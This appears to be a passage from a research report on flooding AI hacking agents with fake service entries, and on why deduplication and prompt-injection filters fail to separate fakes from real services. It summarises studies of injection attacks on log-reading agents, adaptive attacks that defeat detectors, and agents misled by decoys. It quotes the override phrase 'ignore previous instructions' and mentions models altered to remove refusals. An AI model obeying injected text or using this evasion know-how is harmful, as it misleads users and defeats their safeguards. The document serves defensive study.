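Comparing every pair quickly becomes slow as a log grows. The 3,003 entries make about 4.5 million pairs, which a computer can compare in seconds. A log with a million lines has half a trillion pairs, which would take almost six days at a microsecond each.

MinHash avoids most of this work. It applies a hash function to every shingle in a text and keeps only the smallest value. If the function behaves randomly, every shingle in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest value overall. The texts' minimums match when both texts contain that shingle, so the probability of a match equals the texts' Jaccard similarity, s. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers.

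The program then divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and looks for pairs that agree on a whole band:

1. The probability that two texts agree on all r numbers in a given band is s^r.
2. The probability that they fail to agree on that band is 1 − s^r.
3. The probability that they fail on all b bands is (1 − s^r)^b.
4. The probability that they agree on at least one band, which makes them a candidate pair for closer comparison, is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

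With r = 5 and b = 20, a pair with similarity 0.8 becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996, while a pair with similarity 0.3 does so with probability about 0.05. The probability passes one half at a similarity of about 0.5. Changing r and b moves that threshold.

The entry used earlier as an example of a fake shows what this means for a port scan:

`10.20.4.117 5432/tcp open postgresql PostgreSQL DB 14.9 (Ubuntu) host: billing-replica-02`

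The table compares it with three others, using shingles of five characters.

| Second entry | Shared shingles / total | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `10.20.4.118 5432/tcp open postgresql PostgreSQL DB 14.9 (Ubuntu) host: billing-replica-03` | 77 / 89 | 0.87 | over 0.9999 |
| `10.20.9.34 5432/tcp open postgresql PostgreSQL DB 13.4 (Debian) host: hr-archive` | 41 / 116 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
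| `10.20.9.34 3306/tcp open mysql MySQL 8.0.36 host: hr-archive` | 11 / 128 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

MinHash easily catches the first pair, which differ by one digit in the address and one in the hostname. It misses the second pair nine times in ten because the address, version, operating system and hostname all differ, even though both entries describe a PostgreSQL database on the same port. When the product changes too, the two lines share little more than the scan format.

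Fakes do not have to be perfectly varied to get past a filter for repeated text. *CPA-RAG* (2025) describes an attack that uses several language models and several prompts to write false documents. Such a filter cut its success rate by 6.5%, compared with 19.2% for Zou and colleagues' method. The attack's documents were still about twice as repetitive as natural text, with repetition scores of 0.33 and 0.16 respectively. The simpler version of Zou and colleagues' attack scored 0.63.

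Attackers can also produce varied fakes quickly. *CPA-RAG* needed about 20 seconds and eight model calls to produce each document, and by running the calls in parallel it could prepare false documents for 1,000 questions in just over six minutes. A fake service entry is one line long, so generating one should take much less time and computation.

### Clustering by meaning

Shingles measure shared characters, so they miss two sentences that make the same point in different words. "This server was retired last year" and "host decommissioned in 2025" have almost no shingles in common. An embedding model can catch some of these cases. It converts each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

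cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A program can cluster the entries whose vectors are close together and keep one from each cluster.

Embeddings make reworded fakes easier to detect, but fakes can also differ in subject. A good embedding model should separate a payroll database, a warehouse label printer and a test mail server. A defender who asks a language model for 3,000 different services will get many fakes that can't be grouped as duplicates by meaning either.

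At the same time, embeddings can miss small differences that matter. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes research on insiders who alter a figure in a genuine document, for example by raising a published tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. Changing a single number left the cosine similarity of the two versions above 0.999. The similarity might be lower for scan entries, where one number makes up more of the text. But the numbers in a scan entry include the software version, so a clustering program that ignores them could merge a patched server with a vulnerable one.

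An attacker can also write false documents whose vectors are close to that of the user's question. TrustRAG, a published defence, clusters the retrieved documents to find suspicious groups. Mohanty and colleagues argue that clustering cannot separate such false documents from legitimate ones, which are also close to the question, but they did not test TrustRAG.

### No threshold suits both fakes and real machines

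Near-duplicate detection and clustering both need a threshold for how similar two entries must be before the program merges them. If the threshold is strict, the varied fakes stay in the list, but if it is loose, the program starts to merge real services.

This second error is common because real networks are repetitive. Companies run several servers with the same software to share the load or to take over if one fails. *Finding Similar Items* says that mirror websites, which are copies of a site on different hosts, can be expected to have a Jaccard similarity above 90%.

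The first pair in the table, billing-replica-02 and billing-replica-03, could easily be two real machines. Their similarity is 0.87, while the two PostgreSQL entries that a defender might have invented separately score 0.35. Any threshold low enough to merge the invented entries would also merge the replicas, so adjusting the threshold cannot solve the problem.

How much harm the error does depends on the agent's job. An agent installing a security update on 40 identical web servers would miss 39 of them if deduplication left only one entry. The error does less harm to a hacking agent's work, since the same attack may work on any of the 40. The agent could still miss the one server with a weak password, because passwords don't show up in a scan.

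A defender can cause this error on purpose by modelling the fakes on real entries. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) does this with websites. Their system adds links and forms to a site's real pages that lead automated scanners into decoy pages, and it copies the structure, styling and naming of the site's existing components. For example, if a site hides some real forms until they are needed, the system gives a decoy form the same hidden styling. A scanner that rejected every hidden form would then miss the real ones. Zeng and colleagues call this the "evasion-coverage tradeoff". The scanner has to accept some decoys, miss some of the real site or spend more effort telling them apart.

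### Likeness is not truth

Suppose a program could perfectly group the fakes by the template they were made from, and kept one entry from each group. If the 3,000 fakes came from 50 templates, the agent would be left with 50 fakes and three real services, which it could test in a few minutes. But it would still have to test them, because the program doesn't identify which of the remaining entries are fake.

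Group size doesn't reliably show which entries are fake either. A large group may be a batch of fakes or a fleet of real servers, and an entry with no near-duplicates may be a unique server or a carefully written fake. If a real service is grouped with 60 fakes and the program keeps one entry at random, it has a 1 in 61 chance of keeping the real one.

Even one fake left after deduplication can be enough to mislead the model. Mohanty and colleagues cite an attack called CorruptRAG, which adds a single false document for each question and succeeds more than 90% of the time on several datasets. Deduplication doesn't stop this attack because there are no duplicates to remove, and Mohanty and colleagues point out that no surface statistic measures whether a document is false.

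When a polymorphic virus decrypts itself in a simulated computer, its hidden body appears, and an antivirus program can recognise it. Polymorphic fakes differ from viruses in that they have no hidden text in common. The common feature of 3,000 invented services is that nothing real is behind them. The nearest equivalent to running the virus is to connect to a service and try to log in.

### When deduplication works

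Deduplication works well when the fakes come from a small pool of templates, like the viruses built from a few prepared pieces. If a program makes N fakes by choosing at random from T templates, it uses T(1 − (1 − 1/T)^N) different templates on average. A deduplicator that recognises every template perfectly leaves one fake for each template used, so this is also the average number of fakes left.

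| Templates in the pool | Fakes left out of 3,000 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | about 950 |
| 9,000 | about 2,550 |
| A new one for each fake | 3,000 |

Even perfect recognition of repeated templates would remove only about 15% of 3,000 fakes drawn from a pool the size of Portspoof's. Portspoof normally produces far more fakes than that on one machine, so its templates do repeat. Among 65,533 fakes, each template would appear about seven times on average. At the other extreme, one decoy web interface filled 825 pages with the same six fragments, and shingles are good at finding that sort of repetition.

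Repeated replies are also common on the public internet. Censys, a company that maps the internet by scanning it, examined data from February 2021 in *Moving Beyond the Noise by Filtering Internet Pseudo Services*. Nearly 40% of the services it had found were on just 0.2% of hosts, each with more than 100 responsive ports. Most of these hosts gave the same or nearly the same web response on every port. Censys also sampled three addresses belonging to one security provider, each with more than 1,000 open ports. Each address returned the same error page on all but one or two ports.

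Most of the hosts were firewalls, cache servers and similar equipment, though some looked more like honeypots, including one that appeared to be running Portspoof. The success of deduplication on such data is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

Counting the services on each host can catch fakes that comparing text misses. When normalising failed to remove the more varied pseudo services, *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports* discarded every host with more than 10 services. This caught all the pseudo services, and 99% of what it discarded was fake. The rule works because ordinary hosts offer few services. In the Censys data, 60% of hosts had a single open port and only 1% had more than 15.

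Counting open ports is also quick, because the scanner doesn't need to identify the services running on them. When Linux Magazine tested Portspoof, the fake services lengthened a full scan from about 90 seconds to just under 10 hours. An agent that stopped after seeing a few hundred open ports could avoid most of that time.

The mix of services on a host can also reveal that it is a decoy. *SoK*, a survey of honeypots (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), lists too many unrelated services on one machine, such as several databases on a single household device, among the familiar signs. The machine in Portspoof's sample scan clearly shows this sign. Although hardly any two of its banners match, it appears to be an HP printer, a TiVo video recorder, a Netgear router and a Mac server all at once.

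A defender can avoid both checks by spreading the fakes over more addresses, so that each invented host has a small and sensible set of services. At 10 services per host, 3,000 fakes need only 300 addresses, and a private range such as 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255 has more than 65,000. The rule of 10 may also do more harm inside a company than on the public internet. A Windows domain controller, the server that manages user accounts, normally has more than 10 open ports, so a hacking agent that applied the rule would discard one of the most valuable machines on the network.

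## Why do filters and injection detectors let plausible fakes through?

Deduplication can shorten a list, but it doesn't check whether the remaining entries are true. A filter examines an entry or a whole block of tool output and either blocks it or passes it to the agent. Many of the filters available for agents detect prompt injection by looking for commands, and the entry for an invented database contains none. A developer can instead build a filter that judges whether an entry looks real. But when only 3 of 3,003 entries are real, even a filter with a low error rate lets through far more fakes than real services.

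### What each kind of filter looks for

The simplest filters use rules or signatures to search the text for fixed patterns, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions", and drop or mask whatever matches. Rules are ordinary code, so they run in under a millisecond and always give the same answer, but they catch only what their author thought of. A developer could also write rules against decoys, such as one that rejects unlikely version numbers like the 790751705 in Portspoof's sample scan.

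A classifier is a small neural network trained on thousands of texts labelled as safe or malicious. It gives new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter flags everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

A judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the text and answers a question about it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two judges the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. A developer could also ask a judge whether a service looks real, but the judge could base its answer only on the scan entry and what it learned in training.

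According to Liu, developers usually have the detector check each tool output before it enters the agent's context, and the program either drops a flagged output or stops and asks a human. This works for an email with a hidden command, but in a port scan the three real services and the 3,000 fakes arrive in the same output. The detector would have to pass or block them all, unless the program first split the output into separate entries.

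Long tool outputs also make false alarms more likely. The detectors in Liu's study read 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, so they would need to read the 120,000-token listing in 59 to 235 pieces. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, a genuine listing of that length would have a 45% to 91% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

### A false fact contains no instruction to detect

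*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) tested several filters on injected instructions. One was a small language model that Rai trained to label a user's question and the retrieved text, taken together, as safe, suspicious or malicious. Rai then tested this model and two other filters on 300 *PoisonedRAG* passages, which support wrong answers but contain no commands.

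| Filter | Injected instructions caught | Harmless text flagged | False passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's public classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | – |
| Small model before training | 11.6% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| Small model after training | 99.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

The trained model caught nearly every injected instruction but only 2 of the 300 false passages. Before training, it had flagged 14.3% of the false passages. Rai suggests that training may have taught it to look for the form of an injected instruction and weakened a more general tendency to flag suspicious text. The untrained model's higher rate may not reflect much skill, since the test contained no true passages to show how many of those it would also have flagged. Rai considers false facts outside the detector's purpose and recommends a separate check for them.

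Some detectors miss even real instructions if the wording is harmless. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors gave average scores between 0.003 and 0.070 to a mildly worded instruction inside a document. One of them scored the same instruction 0.523 when it stood alone.

A classifier trained on fake services would probably work on fakes from a generator it had seen, but Liu's results suggest that it might not work on fakes from other generators. Liu tested 15 injection detectors on the outputs of two simulated agent environments and on an older collection of injected emails, tables and code. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless text, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the older collection but only 2.1% in one of the agent environments. Its training data included more than 1,000 inputs from the older collection. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style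 text, caught 82.2% and 100% in the two agent environments. Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data.

Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that wording alone generally can't separate true claims from false ones, especially when a language model writes the false ones in a convincing style. Schlichtkrull asked 19 models whether a research agent should include a retrieved document in a summary for its user. All 60 test cases used misleading documents, on subjects such as bogus charities and useless products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose to include 61.7% of them, the lowest rate, and three other models chose to include 98.3%. Larger models weren't consistently more careful, although a judge with broad knowledge might notice contradictions that a small classifier would miss. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 chose to include 78.3% of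 the documents, and the 405-billion-parameter version chose to include 95.0%.

The models did much better with outside evidence. When Schlichtkrull added a sentence refuting the document and a warning about its source, the rates fell to between 0% and 31.7%. Schlichtkrull wrote both for the test, so the result doesn't show that models can find a refutation themselves. An agent scanning an unfamiliar network has no refutation unless it tests the services itself. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more sceptical.

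### What a 95% filter leaves

Suppose a developer manages to build a filter that keeps 95% of real entries and rejects 95% of fakes. In the running example of 3 real entries and 3,000 fakes, it would let through an average of 2.85 real entries and 150 fakes, so less than 2% of what remains would be real.

Before filtering, there is one real entry for every 1,000 fakes. A filter that passes 95% of real entries and 5% of fakes is 19 times as likely to pass a real entry as a fake, so the ratio rises to 19 real entries for every 1,000 fakes. Each further filter of the same quality multiplies the ratio by 19 again, provided that its errors are independent of the others'.

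| Independent filters | Real entries left | Fakes left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 2.85 | 150 | 1.9% |
| Two | 2.71 | 7.5 | 27% |
| Three | 2.57 | 0.4 | 87% |

A filter that keeps 95% of real entries would have to reject about 99.9% of the fakes for half of the remaining entries to be real after a single step.

One 95% filter is still useful to an agent that can test services. Testing entries in random order, the agent would reach its first real service at about the 40th entry on average, instead of the 751st in the unfiltered list. Adding more filters also risks discarding real services. The chance that all three real services pass three independent filters is 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

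Injection detectors' alarms are also less reliable when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, for different mixtures of harmless and malicious text. Changing only the mixture lowered one detector's precision from 89.3% when 1 text in 10 was an injection to 7.0% when 1 in 1,000 was.

Precision also depends on how closely the common items resemble the rare ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that ranks a random attack above a random non-attack 88% of the time. With attacks making up 2% of cases, its precision was 11.7% if the rest were all ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% if they were all hard cases. In a flooded scan, the real services are the rare items, and a defender can make every fake a hard case.

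### Why a second filter often adds little

The improvement from 2% to 27% happens only if the second filter misses different fakes from the first. Suppose 2,850 of the fakes contain a visible error, such as a version number that never existed, and the other 150 do not. A filter that spots every error rejects 95% of the fakes. A second filter that does the same would also reject 95% if tested alone, but neither it nor any further filter of this kind would remove the 150 that passed the first.

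Most cases lie somewhere between this and full independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that also works for filters. If two filters let a fake through with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the probability that both let it through is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two 95% filters, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. The table assumes that their errors on real entries have the same correlation.

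| Correlation (ρ) | Fakes left after two filters | Real entries left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 2.71 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 2.72 | 11% |
| 0.43 | 69 | 2.77 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 150 | 2.85 | 1.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between filters' errors lets through about three times as many fakes as independent errors would. A correlation of 0.43 matches the results in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) for two language-model judges that decide whether an agent's proposed action is too dangerous to run. Each judge missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

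Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models.

However, two filters can read the same text and still make nearly independent errors. Yang also paired a judge with 174 text-matching rules, and 1.3% of the dangerous actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The rules and the judge presumably noticed different signs of danger. Pairing them this way helps only if the text contains such signs, and well-made fakes may have none. The actions also had not been written to evade these particular filters. On a separate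 set of cases, where every filter missed far more, combining rules with a judge gave a smaller share of the benefit expected from independent errors.

### Filters on contaminated logs

An attacker can easily get text into the security logs that a defender's model reads, because web servers record the addresses and usernames that visitors send. Most experiments with such logs have used injected instructions rather than plain falsehoods, so they test filters on the kind of text the filters are supposed to catch.

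*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569, or 20%, contained an attack. The attacks tried to hide an intruder's activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining an input filter, a more defensive prompt and a check on the output cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but left what the paper calls a residual vulnerability of 8.4%. If that means 8.4% of the attacks still worked, about 216 of the 2,569 would get through.

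Karanjai and colleagues split attacks across several log entries to get past filters that examine entries one at a time, and this worked 76.4% of the time. Such filters have similar difficulty with a flood of fake services, because each entry can look ordinary even when the full list does not.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compared four simple setups on an older model, GPT-4o mini. The average attack success rate was 26.6% with a plain prompt and 17.3% when the prompt marked log fields as untrusted data. Adding a keyword filter that masked suspicious phrases to the second setup lowered the rate to 13.2%, while restricting the model to a fixed set of answers instead of adding the filter lowered it to 11.8%.

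Commands and false claims had very different success rates, which can't be seen in these averages. Orders to ignore previous instructions never persuaded the model to label a malicious log entry as harmless. With the plain prompt, false claims of authority, such as a note that an administrator had approved the entry, succeeded 68% of the time. Marking the fields as untrusted cut this to 15%. Adding the keyword filter brought no further improvement; the measured rate was 22%, a difference within the margin of error. When the model wrote summaries, the filter did help against another attack, which imitated the log's structure, cutting its success rate from 75% to 27%.

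In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) placed 32 injected commands and 10 harmless control texts in realistic cloud logs and other records, then asked agents based on eight models to investigate and fix problems. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to run the injected command word for word in 0% of trials, the lowest rate, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2%, the highest.

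Two commercial filters, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Google's Model Armor, flagged one and none of the 32 injected texts, respectively. ProtectAI's open classifier flagged one. According to Shah, all three detected the same commands when the surrounding log text was removed. The timestamps and error messages apparently made the commands look like routine operations, and a fake service entry looks routine throughout.

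Detecting an attack did not always stop it from affecting the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised an injection in 115 of 160 trials and never tried to run the injected command. But in 31 trials it attempted another command that Shah classed as dangerous, compared with none of the 50 trials on harmless texts. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials and 18% of the harmless ones, so the injections may not have caused those attempts.

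### When false claims raise suspicion

Very large amounts of false text can give an attack away. In early 2026 Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network, found a script with thousands of lines of comments telling AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Cloudflare (2026) then scattered between 1 and 1,000 similar comments through each of 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Seven unnamed models classified the scripts as malicious or benign, in 18,400 calls in total.

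| Comments as a share of the file | Scripts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few false claims can sway a model towards a benign verdict while a large share of them signals fraud, but file size may explain much of this pattern. With no added comments, the models caught 94.1% of scripts under 100 KB and 17.6% of those over 3 MB. The same number of comments fills a larger share of a small file, so the bottom rows of the table probably consist mostly of small scripts that the models would have caught anyway.

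Comparing versions with different numbers of comments avoids most of this problem, because each set includes scripts of all sizes. Detection across the seven models averaged 68% with no comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000. The excess comments did raise suspicion, but less than the table suggests, and the effect varied by model. With 1,000 comments, detection rose from 65% to 91% for one model and fell from 90% to 72% for another.

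The surrounding code had a much larger effect than the comments. About a third of the scripts were over 3 MB, often because they contained large, legitimate libraries. Cloudflare attributes the low detection rate on these large scripts partly to diluted attention and partly to limited context windows. The windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so every model received a truncated version of these files, and truncation may have removed the malicious code. Detection was 70% on the ten scripts between 1 and 3 MB. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that fitted in the window, but gives no separate figure for those cases.

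A flooded scan could raise similar suspicion, especially if a small company appears to have 3,003 services. But the comments all repeated one claim, which made the pattern easy to recognise, whereas polymorphic fakes each claim something different. Suspicion is also more useful to an auditor, who needs only one verdict on the whole file, than to an agent, which can correctly decide that a scan is full of fakes and still not know which three entries are real.

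### Attackers who adapt to the filter

The attacks in these log and script experiments were mostly fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and keeps revising the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences this way, some against prompt injection and others against users trying to obtain forbidden answers. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

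Four of the 12 defenses were separate detectors of the kind used to screen tool output. The attack success rate was above 90% against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, but Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Other tests found smaller effects. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over several defences, the success rate of the strongest attack on one small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The filter in *MINE* (2026) held attack success to 4.8% on one dataset and 23.2% on another, even though the attacker knew its algorithm and settings. However, the filter's developers designed that attack themselves, and defences often look stronger in such tests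 than when outsiders attack them.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each response before sending it. That check works because the program has the secret to compare with each response, whereas an agent scanning an unfamiliar network has no list of real services to compare with its results.

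All these tests concerned instructions or forbidden requests, so they don't measure how well a filter for fake services would withstand attack. But the filter's 95% rejection rate would apply only to fakes like those in its test set. Anyone with a copy of the filter could test their fakes on it and plant only the ones it accepts. If half the fakes passed instead of 5%, 1,500 would remain, and only 0.2% of the entries left would be real.

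A network's defender usually can't see which filter a hacking agent uses or what the filter rejects, which gives the agent some protection. A company that protects its own agent with a public detector lacks this advantage, because an attacker can download the same detector.

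## What happens to hacking agents that meet many decoys?

When fakes get past deduplication and filters, a hacking agent has to deal with them itself. Since 2025, several research groups and one security company have tested agents against decoys and compared the results with a control, usually the same attack without the decoys. The agents mostly did worse. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the number of fakes, because few experiments used more than a few dozen and most added something else, such as an alarm or a decoy that answers the agent's commands.

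### Sixty false leads in a task list

The most direct test of volume is a small experiment by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues on PentestGPT, which keeps its notes as a list of possible tasks and picks its next step from it. They started with a list of about 700 tokens containing one obviously valuable task, which was to log in to a machine with credentials the agent had already verified. They then added low-priority tasks about invented vulnerabilities, nonexistent ports and misleading software versions, and checked which task the agent chose after each addition.

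At first the model always chose the login. Once the list reached about 60 tasks and 10,000 tokens, it did so only about 20% of the time. The experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest of their context windows held 128,000 tokens, so overflow can't explain the drop. The models weren't guessing at random either, since a random pick from 60 tasks would be right less than 2% of the time.

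The list described the login's credentials as verified, so the login was also easy to recognise, unlike a real service among well-made fakes. Current models would probably do much better on this test. The number of tasks and the length of the list also grew together, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

The same researchers measured how often a single planted item misleads an agent. They wrote 249 false messages and inserted each into 17 kinds of data, such as command histories, service banners and web pages, which gave 4,233 items. They showed these to three hacking agents, each tested with the same four models. On average, the items misled the agents 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

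The most successful technique, which they call "explode the search space", uses one item to name many vulnerabilities or machines that don't exist. They suggest that it did well because a single item can carry so much false information. But they counted it as a success whenever the false information reached the agent's notes, so the result shows how easily those notes fill up with fakes, not how often the agent's attack then fails.

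The test of complete attacks used 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without decoys and three times with ten decoys. It completed the break-in stage in 14 of 33 attempts without decoys and in none of the 33 with them. The paper's headline result is a 100% success rate for the decoys on 11 machines, but the agent had never broken into four of them even without decoys, so only seven could show an effect.

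Each machine held only ten items, and these varied in purpose as well as wording. The researchers drew them at random from their most successful combinations, which could include false notices, tempting credentials and scripts that raise an alarm. However, they observed that fake vulnerabilities, logins and web directories greatly expanded the agent's notes.

They also calculated what happens when an agent meets several traps. If each trap works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n traps works is

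1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trap has a 50% chance of fooling an agent, the chance that at least one of five traps will fool it is 97%. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues give a figure of over 95% after five traps, even against the most resistant model they tested. The calculation assumes that an agent that sees through one trap is no more likely to see through the next. Tests on newer models cast doubt on that assumption.

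### Nine techniques against seven newer models

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, published in October 2026, describes tests on much more recent models. They included OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber, Anthropic's Opus, and the Chinese models GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each agent started with limited permissions in a simulated company's Amazon cloud account and had two hours to reach objectives such as taking data, running code or gaining more privileges.

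The control already contained canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, so the comparison measures only what Tracebit's extra traps add to ordinary decoys. Tracebit says that each test environment holds around 300 resources and that an agent needs 15 to 20 minutes to take over a test environment completely when it contains no deception. The company runs each technique ten times on every model.

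Most of the nine techniques don't depend on volume. A fake security report labels real targets as canaries so the agent avoids them. Staged encryption gives the agent real code-breaking work to do, and a slow password-recovery service keeps it waiting and retrying. "Needlestack" seems closest to flooding, judging by its name, which suggests a needle hidden among other needles. Tracebit tested every technique separately, but its headline results are for staged encryption and for all nine techniques combined, so they don't show how much Needlestack contributed.

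With all nine traps in place, Astra's runs lasted nearly nine times as long, and it completed fewer than half as many objectives per run. Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that the traps cut attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive.

These numbers warrant some caution because Tracebit sells decoys and "up to 91%" describes the most favourable comparison. The running times also include work agents did after reaching an objective, so a long run is not necessarily a failed one. The effects varied between models. Astra reached its objectives sooner when the environment contained the fake security report, whereas some other agents believed the report and stopped early, while real targets were still open to them.

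Averages can mislead in the other direction too. GPT-5.6 Cyber reached an objective in only four of its ten runs against a technique called HTTP parser pressure, so its average time to a first objective leaves out the other six runs.

Test ranges of this kind are also hard to build. Tracebit describes agents that noticed the cloud account was fake, agents that found footholds left by earlier agents, and successful attacks that the scoring program missed.

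The 825 decoy pages made of six fragments, mentioned earlier as an easy case for deduplication, come from one of GLM's runs. The pages had almost no variety, and GLM recognised that the interface was effectively endless. If each page had carried one fragment chosen at random, the agent would have seen all six after about 15 pages on average, and the other 810 or so would have contained nothing new.

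A much smaller trap did at least as well in Tracebit's earlier tests. Cox reports that one short string, planted in a decoy secret to make the model refuse to continue, cut complete takeovers from 36% of runs to 1% across five models and 152 runs. Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the string and in none with it. A defender therefore doesn't always need many decoys to stop an agent. But the string works only if the model refuses. People circulate "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove the tendency to refuse, and a false lead can still delay those.

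### Ten honeypots and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A more conventional defence is to add a few fake machines to a network. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) describes software for testing such defences on emulated networks of 20 to 50 machines. In the experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked ten times under each of four conditions, writing its own commands and reading the results.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent stole data | Share of commands sent to decoys |
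|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| Static decoys | 0 of 10 | 92% |
| Layered decoys | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Decoys with a simple response | 0 of 10 | 88% |

The basic version of the defence places ten honeypots across the network. The layered version adds fake data and planted credentials that work on the honeypots. In the last version, the defender also reacts when an attacker interacts with a decoy.

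The drop from two thefts to none is weak evidence. If the static decoys had no effect and two of the 20 runs were going to succeed anyway, both would fall in the group without decoys about 24% of the time. Even with all three decoy groups counted together, the chance is about 6%. The agent also failed in eight of its ten runs without decoys, so a defence had little room to show an improvement.

The share of commands is more informative because every run contributes to it, including the many in which the agent would have failed anyway. It was also nearly the same under three different defences. The commands within a run aren't independent, since an agent that enters a honeypot early may send most of its later commands there. But one or two unusual runs couldn't produce an average of about 90% across 30 runs.

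It is less clear what the 90% implies about the model. The natural comparison is with an agent that picks its targets at random, since the control's 0% came from a network with no decoys to attack. One of Perry's networks, which imitates the one in the 2017 Equifax data breach, has two vulnerable web servers, and the honeypots are copies of them. If all ten copies were within reach, an agent choosing at random among the 12 servers would pick a fake 83% of the time. Most of the diversion could therefore come from fakes outnumbering real targets, without any special weakness in how the model reads.

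Decoys can also divert an attacker without stopping it. When Singer and colleagues ran scripted attackers through the same networks, static decoys usually delayed them but didn't keep them from reaching their goals. Layered decoys slowed a script modelled on the Equifax attackers by 49%, but slowed a script that already knew which machines mattered by only 2.5%. A script tries every path until it runs out of time, and an agent more capable and persistent than Claude 3.7 Sonnet might do the same.

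Decoys were much more effective when they triggered a response. The researchers added detailed monitoring of each machine, so that the decoys served mainly to alert the defender when an intruder used one, and the defender could then restore the affected machine. In the Equifax network, the share of goals that one scripted attacker achieved fell from 86% with layered decoys alone to 3% with monitoring, and another's fell from 99% to zero.

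### Hundreds of decoy pages on one website

WebMaze, the system that models its decoys on a site's real pages, comes closer to flooding an agent with them. Zeng and colleagues used it on 12 web applications with 1 to 200 real pages each. For each application, it generated 8 to 405 decoy pages and planted 43 to 7,183 links, forms and other traps leading to them. Three automated scanners, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3, then explored the sites in 216 runs.

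On average, 93% of the distinct pages a scanner requested were decoys. Zeng and colleagues had a list of the vulnerable pages for three of the applications, so they could check how many the scanners reached. On DVWA, a site built for security practice, all three scanners reached every vulnerable page without the defence and none with it. On the OWASP Benchmark, the scanners reached 74% to 100% of the vulnerable pages without the defence and 1% or less with it. On Mutillidae, the share fell from 12% to 47% without the defence to about 5% with it.

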